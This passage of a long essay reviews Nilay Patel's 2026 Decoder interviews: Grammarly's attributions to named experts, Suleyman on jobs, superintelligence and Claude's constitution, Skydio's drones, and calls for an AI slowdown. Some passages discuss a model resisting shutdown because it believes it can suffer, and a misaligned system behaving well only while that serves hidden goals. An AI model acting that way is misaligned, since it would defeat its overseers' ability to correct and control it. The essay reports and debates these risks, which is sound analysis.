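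Patel then asked, "How much do you think you should pay me to use my name?" Mehrotra said that people who publish work hope others will use it and credit them, and that crediting someone requires using their name. He said impersonation was different. Patel repeated the question. Mehrotra said, "We should not be able to impersonate you, period. We did not." When Patel returned to the question later, Mehrotra said that experts should earn money when they build an agent themselves and offer it on Superhuman's platform, which had a 70/30 revenue split. He never named a sum for Grammarly's past use of Patel's name.

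Mehrotra had a serious argument for his distinction. People summarise and interpret one another's work all the time, often wrongly, and name the person they are discussing. If that counted as using someone's likeness, he argued, Patel could not have talked about him on a show the week before. He also said that Grammarly labelled each suggestion as inspired by a particular work, linked to that work, and stated that it had no relationship with the author. A chatbot will imitate a named editor on request without any such label, link or disclaimer. Newton also compared Grammarly with chatbots. He thought Grammarly had behaved worse, because it had made imitation into a feature and charged for it, but he wrote that "the distinction is narrower than I'd like it to be".

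Patel's best reply was to read out the advice that carried his name. The advice was to add emotional words to a smartwatch headline to show why the launch mattered, and it credited his podcast *The Vergecast* as the inspiration. Patel said he had never given such advice in more than 15 years as an editor. A critic who misreads a book is still describing a real book, and readers know that the interpretation is the critic's. Grammarly, by contrast, had put Patel's name beside a made-up opinion generated by a model. Mehrotra conceded that the suggestion was poor, and even that nobody can work out how a person edits from what they publish, but he maintained that using Patel's name was attribution.

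Patel pointed out that the distinction also did not address the legal claim. New York's law covers the use of a living person's name "for the purposes of trade" without written consent, and a company can break it without misleading anyone about who is speaking. Mehrotra said the suit had no merit and left the detailed arguments to the court. Superhuman can still argue there that naming a source inside a paid product is ordinary attribution.

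Mehrotra preferred to talk about YouTube, which won a copyright suit brought by the media company Viacom but, he said, still did more than the law required. His team built Content ID, which finds copies of a creator's video and lets the creator collect the money from them. He wanted Superhuman to give experts a similar choice, and thought a writer with 1,000 followers each paying $100 a year for an agent could make a good living. Patel heard this as a demand that he build a new business because AI companies had taken his existing work for nothing. Mehrotra called it an opportunity that nobody had to accept, and guessed that history teachers would do well from it sooner than writers with an unusual style.

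They also returned to Suleyman's comparison of an AI system to a human reader. Mehrotra thought it was legitimate to ask what should happen when a person reads a book, learns from it and talks about it. Patel answered that no human reader can turn one book into trillions of dollars of business. That much use of a book would normally require many people to buy copies, and the author would earn something from each.

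### The dispute over tone and publicity

AppleInsider published a scathing column about Mehrotra's performance. Its writer called his first answer about the feature "extremely patronizing", said he had repeatedly dodged the question about payment, and praised Patel for staying polite. The transcript supports the charge of dodging. The writer was less fair in saying that Mehrotra wants to replace people with chatbots. In Mehrotra's examples, someone writing an email would get the knowledge of colleagues, a head of sales and a support worker. He also told Patel that he expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, though readers may doubt that forecast.

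Listeners who heard a personal grievance in the interview had some grounds for it. Patel spent a long stretch on one bad headline suggestion, and he had more at stake than he let on. He said that he had not joined Angwin's suit or signed up for the class. But people don't sign up for the kind of class she proposed. If the court certifies it, everyone who fits the description is a member unless they opt out, and Patel fits it. He was open about the connection, though, and asked about matters that affected everyone on the list, such as who had approved the feature and whether the company kept records of whose names it had used. (It had logs, Mehrotra said, and would have to produce them for the lawsuit.)

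Mehrotra got some publicity from the interview. He mentioned Grammarly's 40 million users four times, invited Patel to build an agent on his platform, and finished with a question about what was coming next. Patel can defend giving him the hour only by pointing to what the questions produced. In the introduction he gave Mehrotra credit for turning up and sticking it out, and he has described Decoder as a game that a guest can lose. Two weeks earlier, Superhuman had refused Newton an interview with Mehrotra and emailed him a statement about giving experts "greater control". If Patel had cancelled, the public would have had that statement and the apology, but would not have learned how big the team was, that the logs existed, or how the chief executive tried to defend the feature as attribution.

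That is a good reason to invite such a guest, provided the host tests what the guest says. Patel pressed Mehrotra on attribution for several minutes. He did not challenge Mehrotra's "well before" on the timing of the withdrawal, although the company's own statement from two days before the suit was available to him in Newton's column, which Decoder linked in the show notes.

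## June to December 2026: public hostility, machine consciousness and safety

A month after the Mehrotra interview, Patel released *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation* (Patel, 2026), an essay about why so many people dislike AI. He blamed "software brain", the industry's habit of seeing the world as a set of databases that code can control. A company fits that picture fairly well. It owns its data, can order its departments to connect their systems, and repeats the same processes every day, so AI can take over many of them. A household keeps its email with one company and its messages with another, and has little reason to connect them. Patel automates the lights and shades in his house, but he said Apple, Google and Amazon had spent more than a decade failing to interest most people in doing the same.

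In his view, AI therefore sells to businesses but offers everyone else too little in return for the energy, manufacturing capacity and computer memory it uses. Executives tend to blame marketing. Altman had said he "would love to have better marketing", and OpenAI had just bought a technology talk show, for $200 million by Patel's account. Patel answered that "you can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences", since ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users already knew what they thought of it.

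### The polls and the response

Patel relied mainly on three polls. NBC News found that AI was less popular than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, although nearly two-thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT or Copilot in the previous month. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and only 35 per cent were excited about it. Gallup polled Gen Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, and found that the share who felt hopeful about AI had dropped from 27 to 18 per cent in a year, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22 to 31 per cent.

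AI is unpopular, even among people who use it, but it is harder to tell why from these numbers. Patel later told Suleyman that every poll clearly showed young people liking AI less the more they use it. But young people also have the most to lose if entry-level jobs disappear, as some AI executives keep predicting, so they may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to using it. If those predictions cause part of the anger, the industry does have a communication problem, in addition to any problems with its products.

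Some technologists admired the essay. Willison (2026), a programmer, called it "a superb piece of commentary" in the blog entry *24th April 2026*. Another blog post, *The world is not a database*, recommended it especially to people who want to force everyone to use language models.

Some of Patel's listeners were angrier than he was. Gunmen had shot at the homes of politicians who supported data centres, and someone had thrown Molotov cocktails at Altman's house. Patel condemned the violence and said he expected some commenters to disagree with him. In June he warned Suleyman that he was about to give the response his listeners wanted, "because I hear it from them all the time".

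### Suleyman on value, jobs and superintelligence

Suleyman ran Microsoft's consumer AI products when he was last on the show, in December 2024. By his next interview, which The Verge released on 8 June 2026, he had given them up to train new models, mainly for programmers and companies. Microsoft's revised contract with OpenAI, signed in October 2025, had made this possible.

In Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Patel asked whether any consumer product was worth the anger over training data and data centres. Suleyman said billions of people a month were getting "immense value" from chatbots, citing a mother helping with homework and a small-business owner who needs a cash flow forecast. Patel replied that this was evidently not enough, since the same public was booing AI at graduation speeches and opposing data centres. "Yeah. Fair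 enough," said Suleyman. He thought talk of a singularity or a "job apocalypse" had frightened people, and said they would be right to reject superintelligence if it did not make them healthier and happier. He gave a medical model Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic as an example of what would. Patel said every AI executive now turns to healthcare at this point in the conversation, and Suleyman answered that he had worked on it for more than a decade.

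The other half of Patel's argument, that AI has found its market in business, was also weaker than the essay suggested. Patel brought up Uber, which he thought had used up its annual AI budget without seeing any value, and Amazon, which had removed a leaderboard because employees were running up pointless usage to climb it. Suleyman treated these as ordinary mistakes in a period of excitement, and said people told him every day that the tools were transforming their work.

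Suleyman's case for superintelligence also helps explain why the industry wants so much electricity and land. He said that progress is "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in computing brings a similar gain on tests. If each increase adds five points to a model's score, a gain of 15 points requires a thousand times as much computing. Suleyman said Microsoft's own chip is 30 per cent cheaper than a leading Nvidia one, but that saving offsets very little of a thousandfold increase. He expected the next three increases to take about three years.

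Early in the interview, Suleyman called superintelligence "just around the corner". Near the end, he said it would probably take a couple more big breakthroughs and that nobody knew whether language models were enough. When Patel asked for tight definitions, Suleyman said AGI is as good as most people at most things, while a superintelligence far exceeds people at many tasks and makes its own discoveries. He put the singularity decades away and found the idea "a little bit too wacky".

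The sharpest exchange was about jobs. Four months earlier, Suleyman had told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, naming lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. Patel said this implied that those people would have no jobs. Suleyman replied that he had said "tasks", which labour economists distinguish from jobs, and that people freed from routine work would spend more time on judgement.

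Suleyman was right about the word, and Patel had read too much into it. But the distinction should reassure an accountant only slightly. If AI takes over 60 per cent of the hours in an office of ten, four people can do the rest, and the firm needs the other six only if it finds more work. Suleyman expected cheaper work to lead to more experiments and more value. That may happen, but he gave no reason to think it would happen as fast as the automation. Patel asked twice whether Suleyman still held to the timeline, and Suleyman explained the terminology again.

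Patel also returned to the difficulty of checking AI's output outside programming, such as when a lawyer learns of a mistake from a judge. Suleyman replied that code can run and still be badly designed, and that chatbots had reached human level in conversation, where no automatic check exists. Asked how he measured that, he said his assistant's daily briefing was better than his chief of staff's, and that millions of people used chatbots for emotional support. The comparison is his own impression, and the number of users is evidence of demand, not of good advice. Patel objected that making a good list and helping someone through a crisis are very different abilities.

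Patel and Suleyman also talked, more briefly, about training data. Some companies train a model on the answers of a rival's better model, a shortcut called distillation. Suleyman said Microsoft had avoided this, and that he understood Anthropic's frustration when others took knowledge its team had put together. Patel asked whether he also understood the frustration of writers and YouTubers. Suleyman said he did, and called it "a tricky one". Earlier he had said that Microsoft "paid for and acquired" a very high-quality dataset. When Patel asked whether it had paid for all of it, Suleyman said much of it came from the open web "in the normal way".

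### Is it dangerous to wonder whether Claude is conscious?

Near the end, Patel said Anthropic objects to describing its model Claude as "alive" but will not say whether it is conscious. Suleyman had already published a paper warning against AI that merely seems conscious. He said Anthropic's staff had designed Claude to seem so human that it had "kind of tricked them" into seeing glimmers of consciousness that they had put there themselves.

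Suleyman mainly criticized Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. He argued that because Anthropic trains Claude on it, speculation that would be harmless in an academic paper becomes part of how the model understands itself. He called this "really, really dangerous", since nobody should want a superintelligence with ideas about its own suffering. He also said that the models don't suffer, because suffering is biological and they have nothing like a pain network.

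Suleyman's argument about danger does not depend on his argument about biology, because a model that wrongly believes it can suffer might resist being switched off just as a suffering one would. But it would take experiments to show whether such training makes a model harder to control, and he cited none. He also gave no argument for his claim that only living things can suffer, a philosophical position that many philosophers of mind reject.

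Anthropic's position is more cautious than Suleyman's description of it. In the constitution it published in January 2026, the company calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain and says it takes the question seriously. It declines to treat Claude's statements about its own consciousness as evidence, because Claude learned to talk that way from its training data, including the constitution. Suleyman made much the same point about circular evidence. He also said that Anthropic would consult Claude before deleting earlier versions, but the company promises to preserve the models it has released, barring extreme cases, and to interview each one about its preferences before retiring it. Anthropic also tells Claude in the constitution to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight, which is directly relevant to Suleyman's fear of losing control.

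People still disagree about whether a company should tell a model that it is uncertain whether the model is conscious. Suleyman reasonably worries that the model will build on what it is told. But training Claude to deny any inner life would teach it to state as fact something its makers say they don't know. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said this publicly, and *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, Douthat's New York Times interview with him, used his words "We don't know if the models are conscious" as a headline.

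Patel said he thought he agreed with Suleyman, and objected only that happiness is a better sign of consciousness than suffering. He did not present Anthropic's reasons to Suleyman or ask about Microsoft's stake in the matter, although Suleyman had said earlier that Microsoft buys Anthropic's models and hopes to surpass them.

Other sites picked up this one answer from an interview that lasted an hour and a quarter. The Verge's *Mustafa Suleyman, CEO of Microsoft AI, said it’s “really, really dangerous”* was a short item promoting the episode. ChatAI's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Anthropic’s Claude Consciousness Talk ‘Really, Really Dangerous’* added that Anthropic has never claimed Claude is conscious, a fact missing from the exchange on the show. The Polish site CentrumXP also reported Suleyman's definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

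### Skydio and the limits on drones

Suleyman wanted AI that stays under human control. A week later, on 15 June, Patel asked Adam Bry which humans should have that control. Bry runs Skydio, the largest American drone manufacturer, which sells to armies, police forces and power companies. Patel (2026) asked whether Skydio had red lines, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

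Bry said he had got some of this wrong. Skydio's earlier statements had led people inside and outside the company to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones. When the US Army began experimenting with grenade droppers on the drones, some people felt that Skydio should stop it. Bry decided that this was not the company's place. He argued that soldiers risk their lives and answer to elected leaders, so they, rather than engineers in a Silicon Valley office, should choose their tools.

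Patel distinguished between letting a customer attach a weapon and building one. Skydio could refuse to make a drone that identifies a person and fires. Bry answered that the American military would probably obey a ban in the terms of service, while terrorists and hostile states would ignore it, so the ban would restrain only the better side. That is a fair objection to a contract clause but a much weaker one to a refusal to build. Nobody can misuse a targeting system that Skydio never made, though an enemy might build its own.

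On policing, Bry again said that elected officials decide. City councils have to approve Skydio's police contracts, and he pointed to towns that had removed Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras after residents objected. Skydio also offers police a public dashboard of their drone flights. One woman feared that a police drone had been watching her on her property, so the company added a map of where the camera had pointed. Patel asked how a citizen could verify a record that the manufacturer supplies. Bry said that such questions have no perfect answer, and again pointed to elected sheriffs and police chiefs who have to explain themselves on the news.

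He defended drones as narrower than fixed cameras because they fly only where someone has reported an emergency. He also wanted a drone to respond by default to every emergency call in the United States, which he put at around 300 million a year. That would be more than 800,000 flights a day. Each flight might be justified, but at that rate a city would be under something close to the constant surveillance he said drones avoid.

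### September: the slowdown and the second Suleyman interview

Suleyman returned on 17 September, during a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had reported on 9 September that three Anthropic researchers were warning of human extinction within the decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned to give this warning. Coxon wrote that executives expressed fears in private that they softened for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct.

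Amodei then called for a slowdown himself. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he described the speed of progress as a warning sign. The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and others had made similar calls, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg subtly disagreed.

Just before the Decoder episode, Suleyman published an essay on "model welfare", the idea that companies may owe their AI systems some care. It drew more attention from the technology press than his June remark. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, quoted its statement that "AIs are not conscious" and its warning that Anthropic's training could make AI impossible to control. Daws (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO criticises Anthropic over model ‘rights’*, reported the same criticism.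 Both articles appeared on 16 September, so they are evidence of interest in the essay, not the podcast. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* highlighted Suleyman's call for an "urgent public debate".

Patel introduced *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real* as an attempt to find out what was real in AI safety, whether alignment was up to the task, and whether the industry had to slow down "before it kills us all". According to the full title, Suleyman believes that the threats are real and that Anthropic is making them worse. He agreed with Anthropic that the danger exists but disagreed about the remedy.

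Alignment means giving a system the goals its makers intend. It can fail without anyone noticing, since a system with the wrong goals may behave well as long as doing so serves those goals. In June, Suleyman had asked for AI that was "controllable, contained, accountable, aligned". Containment limits what a system can do even when its goals are wrong. On that view, training a model to consider its own interests may give it a reason to resist being controlled, contained or held accountable.

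In June he had also said that, for the first time, humanity would have to think about what it should invent, instead of inventing as fast as possible. He was describing the computing clusters and the team he was assembling to reach the front of the field in two or three years. Microsoft had more to gain from a slowdown than the companies ahead of it did, if it could use the time to catch up. The September show notes linked to a Verge article about whether the slowdown was a safety pact or a cartel. Patel had asked Obama a version of that question, about large companies and regulation, in 2023.

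Suleyman kept repeating his criticism elsewhere. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reported it again in early December, this time from Matthew Berman's podcast *Forward Future*.

### The missing guests

In April 2026, Patel was still trying to book Altman and Amodei. Neither seems to have come on the show by early December. Amodei did give other interviews that year, to Douthat and CBS News, and Anthropic's product chief had appeared on Decoder in 2024.

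As a result, the show's most detailed criticism of Anthropic's approach to safety in 2026 came from a competitor. Suleyman described the constitution from memory, Patel largely agreed with him, and nobody was there to correct what he said about deleting old models. Listeners could find Anthropic's reasons in its documents or in other people's interviews, but they could not hear Patel test them.

Patel's essays are no substitute for his interviews, because a person in a recording can't correct him. In the April essay, he introduced a recording of Amodei by saying that Amodei thinks AI will wipe out all the jobs, and insisted that this was "not even remotely an exaggeration". In the recording, Amodei talks about entry-level white-collar work, says the future is hard to predict, and worries that there may be a serious employment crisis. His claim is alarming, but much narrower than Patel's version.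 Patel made a similar leap with Suleyman's forecast in an interview six weeks later, and Suleyman stopped him at once.

Patel thinks of the essays as columns, and a columnist has no duty to give the other side equal time. But the essays make the missing interviews matter more, because regular listeners know in detail why Patel distrusts the industry's promises, while the heads of two of the labs making those promises have yet to answer him on his show.
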